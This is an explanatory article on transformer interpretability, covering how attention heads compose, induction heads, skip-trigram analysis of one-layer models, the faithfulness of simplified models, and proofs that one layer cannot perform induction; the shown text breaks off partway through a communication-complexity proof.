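# How attention heads compose in transformers, and how far minimal models represent larger ones

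## How attention heads work and what it means for them to compose

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all large language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To predict well at one position, it has to use information from other positions. Attention heads are the components that move this information. Small transformers have a handful of heads and large ones have thousands, arranged in layers that run in sequence. Heads in later layers therefore work on information that earlier heads have already changed. This lets a pair of heads do together what neither can do alone, which researchers call composition. Most of the vocabulary for composition comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic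 that analyzed transformers with at most two layers.

### The residual stream

A transformer first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in a learned table called the embedding. It then keeps one running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output back to them. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

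Standard transformers alternate between attention layers, which contain the heads, and feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs, which transform the vector at each position separately. The account below leaves out the MLPs, as Elhage and colleagues mostly did, because heads can interact without them and leaving them out makes the algebra exact, apart from some rescaling.

Since layers only add, the vector that a later layer reads is the original embedding plus the output of every earlier head. Each head reads this vector with a linear map, and applying a linear map to a sum is the same as applying it to each part and adding the results. What a later head reads is therefore the sum of a share from the embedding and a share from each earlier head. The shares from earlier heads may be small. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large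 ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128, so a later head can easily read from a different part of the space than an earlier head writes to and be unaffected by it. Heads in successive layers can compose, but whether they do depends on training.

### One head, two circuits

The residual stream at position $i$ is a vector $x_i$. An attention head at position $i$ reads from positions $j \le i$ in two stages. First, it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and, for each position $j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ is the attention score for that pair, and a softmax over the scores gives weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, called the attention pattern. Second, the head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position, averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position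 $i$.

Substituting the definitions shows that the four matrices only ever matter in pairs. The score is

$$q_i^T k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K,$$

and the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

(Working models also divide the scores by a constant, which does not affect this analysis.) The matrix $W_{QK}$ gives the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The matrix $W_{OV}$ gives its OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and the form in which it writes the result. Combining the matrices is meant to help people understand the model, not to run it, since multiplying by the combined matrices takes far more computation than multiplying by the separate ones.

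A thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues cleanly separates the two parts of an attention head. Suppose we run an attention-only model on a text and save every attention pattern, then run it again on the same text, forcing every head to use its saved pattern. Leaving aside the normalisation step before each layer, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. All the remaining nonlinearity therefore comes from the choice of where to attend, and the difference between the kinds of composition follows from that.

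### Queries, keys and values as points of entry

A later head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, and an earlier head can affect it through any of the three. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output contributes to the later head's queries. In K-composition it contributes to the keys, and in V-composition to the values.

To see what each does, take one head in the first layer and one in the second, and mark their matrices and patterns (1) and (2). Let $u_i$ be what the first head wrote at position $i$. The second head then reads $x_i + u_i$ where it used to read $x_i$, and its attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

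$$(x_i + u_i)^T W_{QK}^{(2)} (x_j + u_j).$$

Multiplying out gives four terms. The term in $x_i$ and $x_j$ is the score the second head would have computed without the first head's output. The term in $u_i$ and $x_j$ is Q-composition, where the first head's output at the destination changes the second head's query. The term in $x_i$ and $u_j$ is K-composition, where the first head's output at the source changes the second head's key. The last term, in $u_i$ and $u_j$, involves both. Doing the same multiplication through a whole model gives path expansion, a sum with one term for each route from input tokens to output.

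All of these terms enter before the softmax, so Q- and K-composition change the second head's attention pattern and allow patterns that no single-layer head could have. A first-layer head scores a pair of positions from the tokens at those positions, and sometimes from where they are in the text. With composition, the score can also depend on tokens elsewhere, because an earlier head has copied information about them to one of the two positions.

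V-composition leaves the pattern alone and changes what travels along it. Following the first head's output through the second head's OV circuit gives, at position $i$,

$$\sum_m \left(A^{(2)} A^{(1)}\right)_{im}\, W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_m.$$

The V-composition term has exactly the form of a single head's output. Its attention pattern is the product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$, whose weights also sum to one, and its OV matrix is the product $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. The first head moves information from position $m$ to some position $j$, and the second moves it from $j$ to $i$. Elhage and colleagues call the result a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the preceding token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. If one head attends to the previous clause and the other to a clause's subject, the pair can fetch the subject of the previous clause. Q- and K-composition do not reduce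 to a combined head like this, because the first head's output affects the second head's output only through the softmax.

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers of twelve heads. Any two heads in different layers could form a virtual head, and there are 9,504 such pairs. Yet when Elhage and colleagues removed the virtual heads' joint contribution from a two-layer model, its predictions got only slightly worse. They guessed that virtual heads would matter more in larger models, which have many more of them, but did not measure this. K-composition was the kind of composition that mattered in the two-layer model.

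### An induction head on a short sentence

K-composition in that model produced induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to larger models. It gives the example of a text that reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where an induction head raises the probability of "sat".

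Two heads share the work. The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends mainly to the token just before and writes a record of that token into the residual stream. If we count each word as one token, and the full stop as another, the stream then holds the following:

| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none |
| 2 | cat | The |
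| 3 | sat | cat |
| 4 | on | sat |
| 5 | the | on |
| 6 | mat | the |
| 7 | . | mat |
| 8 | The | . |
| 9 | cat | The |

The induction head, in a later layer, then predicts what follows position 9. Its query comes from the current token, "cat", and its keys come from the records in the right-hand column. Only the record at position 3 matches, so the head attends to that position, one place after the earlier "cat", and its OV circuit copies the token there, "sat". Once "sat" is added to the text, the same steps lead to position 4 and "on", so the pair of heads can repeat the whole sentence. When no record matched, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special token at the start of the text and contributed almost nothing.

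In the vector at position 3, the record "cat" determines whether the head attends there. Everything the head copies comes from the token "sat", which doesn't affect where the head attends.

This is K-composition because the earlier head's output enters at the position that the later head attends to, through its keys. In the expanded score above, a previous-token head makes $u_j$ equal to $W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{j-1}$, so that the K-composition term reads

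$$x_i^T\, W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_{j-1}.$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If the product of the two matrices gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. A single layer has no such term. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) observes that the second "cat" and the word "sat" share no information until some head adds it.

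Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that each head's key could blend the current position's key with the previous position's, in a learned proportion. Standard one-layer transformers never develop much in-context learning, which is the ability to use material in the prompt to predict better without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. With blended keys, one-layer models did develop it, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than their standard counterparts. The experiment supports the claim that a shifted key is what one-layer models lack, but it is weaker evidence about large models, where the change made less difference.

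A model can also produce the same behaviour through Q-composition. Here the earlier head attends from the second "cat" back to the first and fetches its position, number 2. The later head's query then shifts that number by one to select position 3. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this "pointer arithmetic" in GPT-2. It needs positional information in the residual stream, which they kept out of the models they trained themselves. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of both versions, adds that heads using Q-composition seem to form less easily. Seeing a head complete repeated text is therefore not enough to tell which kind of composition it uses.

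The rule does not depend on what the tokens mean. Olsson and colleagues tracked how models' predictions for individual tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter novel changed during training. When induction heads formed, the models got much better at completing the name "Dursleys", which recurs often. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". Some more elaborate heads use a looser rule, matching several preceding tokens approximately instead of one exactly.

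### Testing with repeated random tokens

Induction is hard to distinguish from general knowledge of language on ordinary text. A model may predict "sat" after "The cat" because cats often sit. Researchers therefore draw a sequence of tokens at random from the vocabulary, repeat it, and observe the head during the repeat. Statistics learned in training don't help predict such a sequence, so a head that attends to the right earlier token must be relying on the repetition.

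The induction score puts a number on this. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) give it as a formula in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. For a sequence of $N$ tokens shown twice, the score is

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1},$$

where $A_{N+k,\,k+1}$ is the attention that the head pays, from the $k$-th token of the repeat, to the token one place after that token's first appearance. With A B C D E A B C D E, the second A sits at position 6 and the formula takes its attention to position 2, where the first B is. The score is the average of such weights over the repeat, and it runs from 0 to 1. Protocols vary. Bajaj and colleagues repeated a sequence of 1,000 common tokens once, whereas Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, showed them four times and called the result a prefix-matching score.

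A high score from a very short context is weak evidence of induction. A head that spread its attention evenly would score close to zero in a long text, but *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) points out that it would score 0.25 in a context of four tokens. In that study's simulations of random attention, the threshold for exceeding chance was 0.72 for contexts of four tokens, 0.35 for eight and 0.16 for sixteen.

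The prefix-matching score measures only attention. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that also copies, so they scored copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. One head in their 40-layer model, which seemed to help with translation, had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. There is also no natural cut-off between induction heads and other heads. Olsson and colleagues found a distinct group of high scorers, though it was more clearly separated in small models than in large ones. Bajaj and colleagues, working with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, report average scores between 0.26 and 0.54 and say that most heads within a model had similar scores. Those averages are surprisingly high if only a few specialised heads perform induction, and they mean that the number of heads counted as induction heads depends heavily on the cut-off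 and the test.

### Small models and the question of what they represent

Researchers turned to small models because they permit analyses that are impractical in large ones. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. The MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they apply a nonlinear function, so the matrices can't be multiplied out as the algebra above requires. In a two-layer attention-only model, researchers can write down and inspect every interaction between heads. Small models also take less compute to study. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times, but only in their small models. They had 200 saved checkpoints from the training of each small model and 14 or 15 for each large one. Models that can be analyzed this fully are still needed. In their survey *Understanding AI from the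 Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as models grow.

The strategy works only if what the small models contain also occurs in the models that people use. Trott (2025) treats this as a sampling problem in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Each trained model, with its own architecture, starting weights and training data, is one draw from a population that nobody has defined, and a finding about one model does not by itself justify a claim about the others. Saying that two models share "the same" circuit can also mean several things. Their heads might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at similar depths, or connect to other heads in the same way.

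Trott considers induction heads good candidates for generalising on all four counts. The evidence is weakest for depth. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly before the halfway point in models of 24 and 40 layers. The connection to previous-token heads has better support. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, cut its accuracy at continuing repeated synthetic sequences from 4.05% to zero. When randomly chosen heads were removed instead, accuracy was 4.40%. The contrast is clear, though even the intact model rarely succeeded. In a second model, OLMoE, the same removal cut accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but random removals also lowered it to 1.30%, so less of that drop is specific to the previous-token heads.

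Other behaviours may generalise less well. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" using a circuit that spans several layers of heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of the task and found that a single layer with two heads solves it perfectly. Heads in the same layer cannot compose, so this model solves its task without the composition that GPT-2 small uses. Adhikari suggests that broad training may make the larger model's circuit more complicated than the task requires. Another possible explanation is that the symbolic task was much easier, with six names and two fixed templates instead of English sentences. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

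## When a model counts as simple enough to analyse

Adhikari's one-layer model is easy to analyse, but it is of little use for studying composition because its heads do not compose. A minimal model is useful only if it shows the behaviour under study. Two-layer transformers show induction while standard one-layer ones do not, and researchers have since supported this observation with proofs that one layer is too few.

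A model with few parameters can still be hard to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of transformers and recurrent networks (an older design that reads its input one step at a time) trained on algorithmic tasks. These models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, yet according to *AlgZoo*, the field is not close to fully understanding them. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied are much larger. A typical one had 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, as wide as that of the smallest GPT-2. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the embedding table alone has some 38 million parameters.

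The difference comes partly from the standard, since ARC wants full understanding and most researchers accept less, and partly from the structure of the models. Researchers seldom state what structure they need, but their choices imply that they want to write the model exactly as a sum of paths from input tokens to output, with few enough paths to inspect. They also want to interpret the weights along each path in terms of tokens.

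Researchers also choose whether to train a model on real text or on a designed task, such as matching brackets. A model trained on real text learns the same task as a large language model, so its circuits may recur in one, but nobody knows in advance what algorithm it should learn. With a designed task, researchers can compare the model with a known solution, but the task may reward a shortcut that would be useless on real text, as Adhikari's may have done.

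### What Elhage and colleagues left out

Elhage and colleagues arrived at models with this structure by simplifying the transformer. They describe one simplification, removing the MLP layers, as a very substantive change. They removed these layers partly because attention heads raised problems that had not come up in earlier work on vision models, and partly because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. They call this a major weakness of their work.

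"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes two other omissions as superficial. One is biases, the constants that a layer adds whatever its input. If we give the residual stream an extra dimension that always equals one, a bias becomes an ordinary weight on that dimension, so ignoring biases loses nothing essential.

The other omission is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. The models include this step, but the analysis ignores it. For each vector, the step subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned scaling and offset. Everything except the division can merge into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number, which changes how much the paths through that point count but not what any of them computes. Elhage and colleagues note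 that paths through different layers get different multipliers, so the importance of virtual heads built from different layers cannot be compared directly. It is therefore fair to call the omission superficial when studying what a path does, but less so when studying how much it matters.

The limit of two layers belongs to neither group. It was a starting point, from which they meant to work up to larger models.

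Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the MLPs, which hold two thirds of the parameters, and that the share it cannot explain is probably larger still, because many heads in a standard model interact with the MLPs. The algebra still works up to the first MLP. In a one-layer transformer with an MLP, the input to each neuron is a sum of paths from tokens, just as the logits are in a model without an MLP. The effect of the last MLP's neurons on the logits is also linear. The expansion stops at the neurons themselves, most of which Elhage and colleagues found hard to interpret. They still expected to explain parts of large models this way, because they had seen circuits made up only of heads and embeddings in standard transformers.

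### Counting the paths

Once we fix the attention patterns of an attention-only model, each head is a linear map. A layer of 12 heads is a sum of 13 linear maps, one for each head and one, the identity $I$, that passes the residual stream on unchanged. Layers in sequence multiply, so the logits of a two-layer model are

$$W_U\Big(I + \sum_{b=1}^{12} H^{(2)}_b\Big)\Big(I + \sum_{a=1}^{12} H^{(1)}_a\Big) W_E\, t,$$

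where $t$ stands for the input tokens, $W_E$ for the embedding, $W_U$ for the unembedding, and each $H$ for one head with its pattern fixed. Multiplying out the brackets gives 1 path straight from the embedding to the unembedding, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer, which are the virtual attention heads. The total is 169, and a patient researcher could look at every one.

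Each further layer multiplies the count by 13. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out a second sum, which produces the attention scores. The query and key of a head in the last layer are each a sum over all the paths through the layers below, and the score multiplies the two. The table gives the counts for both sums. Both counts exclude the MLPs, and the count for the scores is taken with the patterns in the layers below fixed.

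| Layers of 12 heads | Paths to the logits | Terms in one last-layer head's attention score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 169 | 169 |
| 3 | 2,197 | 28,561 |
| 12 | about 2.3 × 10¹³ | about 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

The model in the bottom row has the same number of layers and heads as the smallest GPT-2, which is very small by present standards. About three quarters of its paths to the logits run through eleven or twelve heads, so long paths can't be treated as rare exceptions.

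The number of paths is an upper limit on the work, and most paths may contribute almost nothing, as with the virtual heads in the two-layer model. But an analyst has to show that a path is negligible before leaving it out, and with 23 trillion paths, that means measuring them in large groups. Elhage and colleagues did this for the virtual heads by simultaneously removing all paths that pass through more than a chosen number of heads. Their method measures the group's total contribution but doesn't explain any individual path.

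### What a one-layer model computes

A transformer without attention layers predicts the next token from the current one alone. Its logits are $W_U W_E\, t_i$, so at best it learns bigram statistics, meaning how likely each token is to follow another. Every transformer contains this direct path. In larger models it seems to help with pairs that no general rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

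One layer of attention adds one term for each head. With $t_i$ a vector that picks out the token at position $i$, the logits there are

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j,$$

and the pattern $A^h$ comes from the scores $t_i^T\, W_E^T W^h_{QK} W_E\, t_j$, leaving aside the effect of position. Both products of matrices in the head's term have one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the first says how much an attended token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token, and an entry in the second says how strongly one token attends to another. This is the sense in which the weights are readable. Elhage and colleagues call what a head learns a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form "A … B C", in which token A, somewhere earlier, changes the chance that C follows the current token B. On their account, a one-layer attention-only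 model is a set of bigrams plus several sets of skip-trigrams.

The largest entries included recognisable facts. One skip-trigram links "Israel" and a current token "K" to "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, raising the probability of whatever token they attended to. A summary measure based on the matrices' eigenvalues classed 10 of 12 heads in one model as copying heads. Elhage and colleagues warn that the measure isn't proof, since a matrix can score well and still lower the probability of some of the tokens it is meant to copy. Some heads also did a restricted form of induction. Many names are a single token after a space and two tokens without one, so after reading "R" a head could attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

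The weights also explain a kind of mistake. Suppose a head has learned to complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". Its OV circuit then makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely after either word, because what it writes depends only on the token the head attends to. The head must therefore also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, though other heads or the bigrams may cancel some of the error. Elhage and colleagues found such errors often, but did not measure how much they harm the model's predictions or whether they persist in larger models.

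Elhage and colleagues say they understand a one-layer model in the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is fully understood, but each head's expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, far more than anyone can hold in mind. Two smaller difficulties are that a weight may be zero only because another head does the same job, and that attention scores for different current tokens are not on a common scale.

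### When skip-trigrams compete

A later criticism is that even this claim is too strong, because a one-layer model can do things that no set of skip-trigrams can. One example is predicting the last word in a language with only four sentences: "red left so yes", "red right so no", "blue left so no" and "blue right so yes". Neither the colour nor the direction helps by itself, since "yes" and "no" are equally common after each.

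If the model were a sum of skip-trigrams, each colour would add a fixed amount $f$ to the score of "yes" over "no", each direction a fixed amount $g$, and the bigram from "so" a constant $c$. The two "yes" sentences require

$$f(\text{red}) + g(\text{left}) + c > 0, \qquad f(\text{blue}) + g(\text{right}) + c > 0,$$

and the two "no" sentences require

$$f(\text{red}) + g(\text{right}) + c < 0, \qquad f(\text{blue}) + g(\text{left}) + c < 0.$$

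Adding the first pair gives a positive total, and adding the second pair gives a negative one. But the two totals contain exactly the same terms, so no choice of amounts can work.

A single layer with two heads solves the task easily. From "so", the first head attends almost entirely to "blue" if it is present, and then writes nothing. If the sentence began with "red", the head attends to the direction instead and writes "yes" for "left" and "no" for "right". The second head attends to "red" in the same way, and if the sentence began with "blue", it writes "no" for "left" and "yes" for "right". This solution depends on the weights in an attention pattern summing to one, so that more attention to one token means less to the others. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this normalisation in a footnote but do not develop it.

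One reply is that skip-trigrams are still the right units, as long as we remember that they compete for attention. An entry in the QK matrix then measures how strongly a skip-trigram competes, but how much attention it gets also depends on what else is in the text. The expanded matrices contain everything needed to work that out, so we can still describe the model in terms of skip-trigrams, but we can no longer read an entry in isolation. For example, suppose a head suggests related nouns in news articles but, in computer code, attends to programming keywords and writes nothing. A list of its strongest noun pairs would not show that programming keywords stop it from suggesting nouns.

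This leaves a disagreement about how far an explanation should depend on the texts a model is actually given. Without those texts, no one can tell which of the many possible competitions ever take place, but an explanation that relies on them too closely may fail on unfamiliar text, where people most need one.

Competition does occur in models trained on real text. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for it in GPT-2 small. They described each head's output in terms of features, which are directions that each represent one recognisable property, and searched the weights for rules that predict when a feature is active. Many rules were skip-trigrams in a broad sense, such as a Canadian city followed later by "speaks", which promotes "English". Others required a distracting token to be absent. If the city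 is Montreal, for example, it draws the head's attention and "English" loses its support. They found rules of this sort for over a quarter of the features in the first layer, though other passages of the paper give a higher share. Texts containing the distracting token also tended to activate the feature less.

About 100 skip-trigram rules were enough to describe most features well, so the simple reading is a useful approximation. However, the test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all. The simple reading is least reliable in later layers, where composition takes place. The rules fit less well there because these layers read the output of earlier ones and so need longer rules.

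### The case for toy language models

One- and two-layer language models are of little interest in themselves, so an obvious objection is that the effort of interpreting them would be better spent on larger models. The usual defence is that, unlike models trained on designed tasks, they learn from text in the same way as large models. Their inputs and outputs are readable, and with so few layers in between, complications have little room to build up.

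Particular circuits found in small models might carry over to large ones. Induction heads are the best example, and knowing about them also helped researchers make sense of the more complicated circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict "Mary". Expecting circuits to carry over assumes that different models trained on text arrive at some of the same solutions.

Studying small models may also build skill. People who take them apart learn which concepts and tools are useful, and the division of a head into QK and OV circuits came out of such work. This is a weaker argument, since some techniques that succeed in toy models do less well in larger ones, and it may be hard to tell in advance which. The case for doing a good deal of work on toy models therefore depends on also testing whether the results transfer, and on this view a failure to transfer is informative too.

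*AlgZoo* gives a different reason for studying small models, one that doesn't require their circuits to recur in larger ones. Researchers probably need to find it easy to fully understand a model with a few hundred parameters before they can fully understand one with billions. ARC thinks researchers who aim for full understanding have put too little work into complete accounts of slightly complex models, compared with partial accounts of very complex ones. A good toy model by this standard is still too hard for existing methods, whereas Elhage and colleagues wanted one that existing methods could handle.

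### Simplifying a model that is already trained

Instead of training a small model, researchers can simplify a larger one. They might keep only the main directions in a head's keys and queries, or replace a layer with a more readable network trained to imitate it. An analysis of a small trained model can be exactly right about that model and still not apply to any other. Simplifying the larger model keeps the analysis directed at the right model, but the simplified version may not behave the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens this version to a model organism in biology, in that an explanation drawn from it explains the substitute first and holds for the original only if the substitute is faithful.

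How faithful a simplified model appears to be to the original depends on the inputs used to test it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets. Each layer had one attention head and an MLP. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The models learned something close to a known algorithm, in which the first layer computed each position's nesting depth and the second used this to attend to the most recent bracket still open. The models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting than in training.

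The researchers then simplified the second head by projecting its keys and queries onto the few directions along which these vectors varied most, and compared the predictions with the original model's. On familiar arrangements, four directions were enough for almost complete agreement. On unfamiliar ones, the simplified model often failed where the original succeeded, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated what the original could do. Another simplification, in which the head attended only to the highest-scoring position, would have led to a slight overestimate, because it matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

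The same thing happened with a less artificial task. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads agreed with the originals less often in the new languages, though deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was widest when the model had to complete a name used earlier in the code, and much of it came from one head that seemed to be an induction head. After they cut this head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for such names in Java but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Studying only the simplified head would therefore lead a researcher to underestimate how well induction transfers to new languages.

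One explanation is that the simplification keeps whatever varies most in the sample used to build it. In the bracket models, the directions that varied most distinguished odd from even depths, which is often enough for familiar sequences. Finer distinctions between depths accounted for little of the variation. Building the simplification from a wider sample might close some of the gap, but a feature can matter even if it varies little in any sample. The models were small, and the experiments simplified one head at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could make the mismatch worse, but the experiments did not test this.

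More recently, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a similar weakness in readable networks that stand in for larger models. They tested replacements for five open models with up to about two billion parameters. They searched for rewordings of a sentence that disturbed the result, while trying to keep its meaning, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Replacing one word with a synonym could lower the average overlap across layers to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. Rephrasing the whole sentence could lower it to between 0.13 and 0.54.

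These figures come from a search for damaging changes, so they show how large the effect can be, not how large it is under ordinary rewording. The stand-in is also not always the cause, since a single synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff also trained a replacement network to stay close to GPT-2 under such changes, which lowered their upper bound on the error by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

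Unfamiliar data is therefore the natural test of an explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of how models change during training, argues that an interpretation that has found a real mechanism should predict the model's behaviour on new data, chosen so that the mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts do not. The explanation of induction heads passes a test of this kind, because the heads can complete repeated random tokens, which look nothing like their training text.

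An interpretation can also predict behaviour without having the mechanism right. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly but differ on other inputs. They could predict which rule a model would follow on new data from its attention patterns on familiar data. But removing the components behind a pattern showed that the pattern sometimes worked against the rule it predicted.

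Researchers can also train a model to be simple enough to analyse directly, without a stand-in. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work on weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with a limit on the number of connections so that their circuits are compact and easier to find. However, a sparse model has to be much larger than an ordinary one to be equally capable, which makes the approach impractical at the scale of current language models.

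## Proofs about the layers and heads that composition needs

A one-layer model may fail to learn induction because no setting of its weights performs induction, or because training didn't find one that does. Failed training runs aren't enough to determine which is true, but a proof can be. A proof can show that a given number of layers and heads is enough by constructing weights that work, or establish a lower bound by showing that no weights work with fewer layers or heads.

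### An induction head built by hand

This example uses an alphabet of three tokens and the sequence A B C A, after which an induction head should predict B. Each token $t$ is a one-hot vector $e_t$, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The residual stream has a token block, a record block and an answer block, each with room for one such vector. The embedding writes the current token into the token block and leaves the others empty.

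The first-layer head is a previous-token head that writes into the record block. Leaving out the answer block, the vector at position $j$ is then $x_j = (e_{t_j}, e_{t_{j-1}})$. The second-layer head compares the token block at the current position with the record block at every position:

$$W_{QK}^{(2)} = \beta\begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_i^T W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j = \beta\, e_{t_i}^T e_{t_{j-1}}.$$

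The score is $\beta$ where the recorded token matches the current one, and 0 everywhere else. At the final A, with $\beta = 5$, the head computes the following:

| Position | Token block | Record block | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | empty | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention on B is $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98. The OV circuit copies the token block of each attended position into the answer block, and the unembedding reads only the answer block. B therefore gets by far the highest score.

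In longer texts, attention is spread over more positions. With 1,000 positions and one match, $\beta = 5$ would put only 0.13 of the attention on the matching token. Keeping it at 0.98 requires a $\beta$ of about 10.8, or about 17.7 with a million positions. The required $\beta$ grows with the logarithm of the length, so very long texts do not need enormous weights.

If A has occurred several times, this head divides its attention equally among the tokens that followed it. Whether that is correct depends on the definition of the task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, notes that different versions of induction need slightly different solutions.

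The example assumes that the first-layer head can find the preceding position. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, showed how it can do so with a common method of encoding position, which lowers the attention score by a fixed amount $p$ for each further step back. The preceding token then gets at least $1 - e^{-p}$ of the attention, which is over 0.99 for $p = 5$. They proved that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, no MLPs and a residual stream twice as wide as a token vector can approximate an induction head, with an error that shrinks like $e^{-p}$ regardless of the text's length. This is consistent with the need for a growing $\beta$, because the induction head they approximate is a soft one, whose attention spreads out over long texts if its match strength stays fixed.

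### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer needs to be very large to do the same job. Their version of the task asks for the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence, and the model must be right on every possible sequence. They measure size as the product of the number of heads $h$, the embedding dimension $m$ and the bits of precision $p$ in each number. For sequences of length $n$, this product must grow at least in proportion to the length:

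$$hmp = \Omega(n).$$

Two layers are enough with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and about $\log n$ bits of precision, provided the vocabulary has at most $n$ tokens. The gap is exponential because $n$ is exponential in $\log n$. Doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the size that the bound requires of one layer, but adds only a fixed number of bits to the two-layer solution, so the gap doesn't mean that a one-layer model must grow exponentially with the text.

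The proof turns the model into a conversation between two people. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, and Bob holds a number between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his number, and Bob must name the bit at that position in her string. Her message must have at least $k$ bits, because with fewer, two different strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them wherever they differ.

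Alice and Bob can write this problem as an induction task. Alice puts her bits in the even positions. Bob puts 0 in the odd positions, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and adds another question mark at the end. If Alice's string is 1 0 1 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the sequence is

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

and the right continuation is the token after the earlier question mark, which is Bob's bit.

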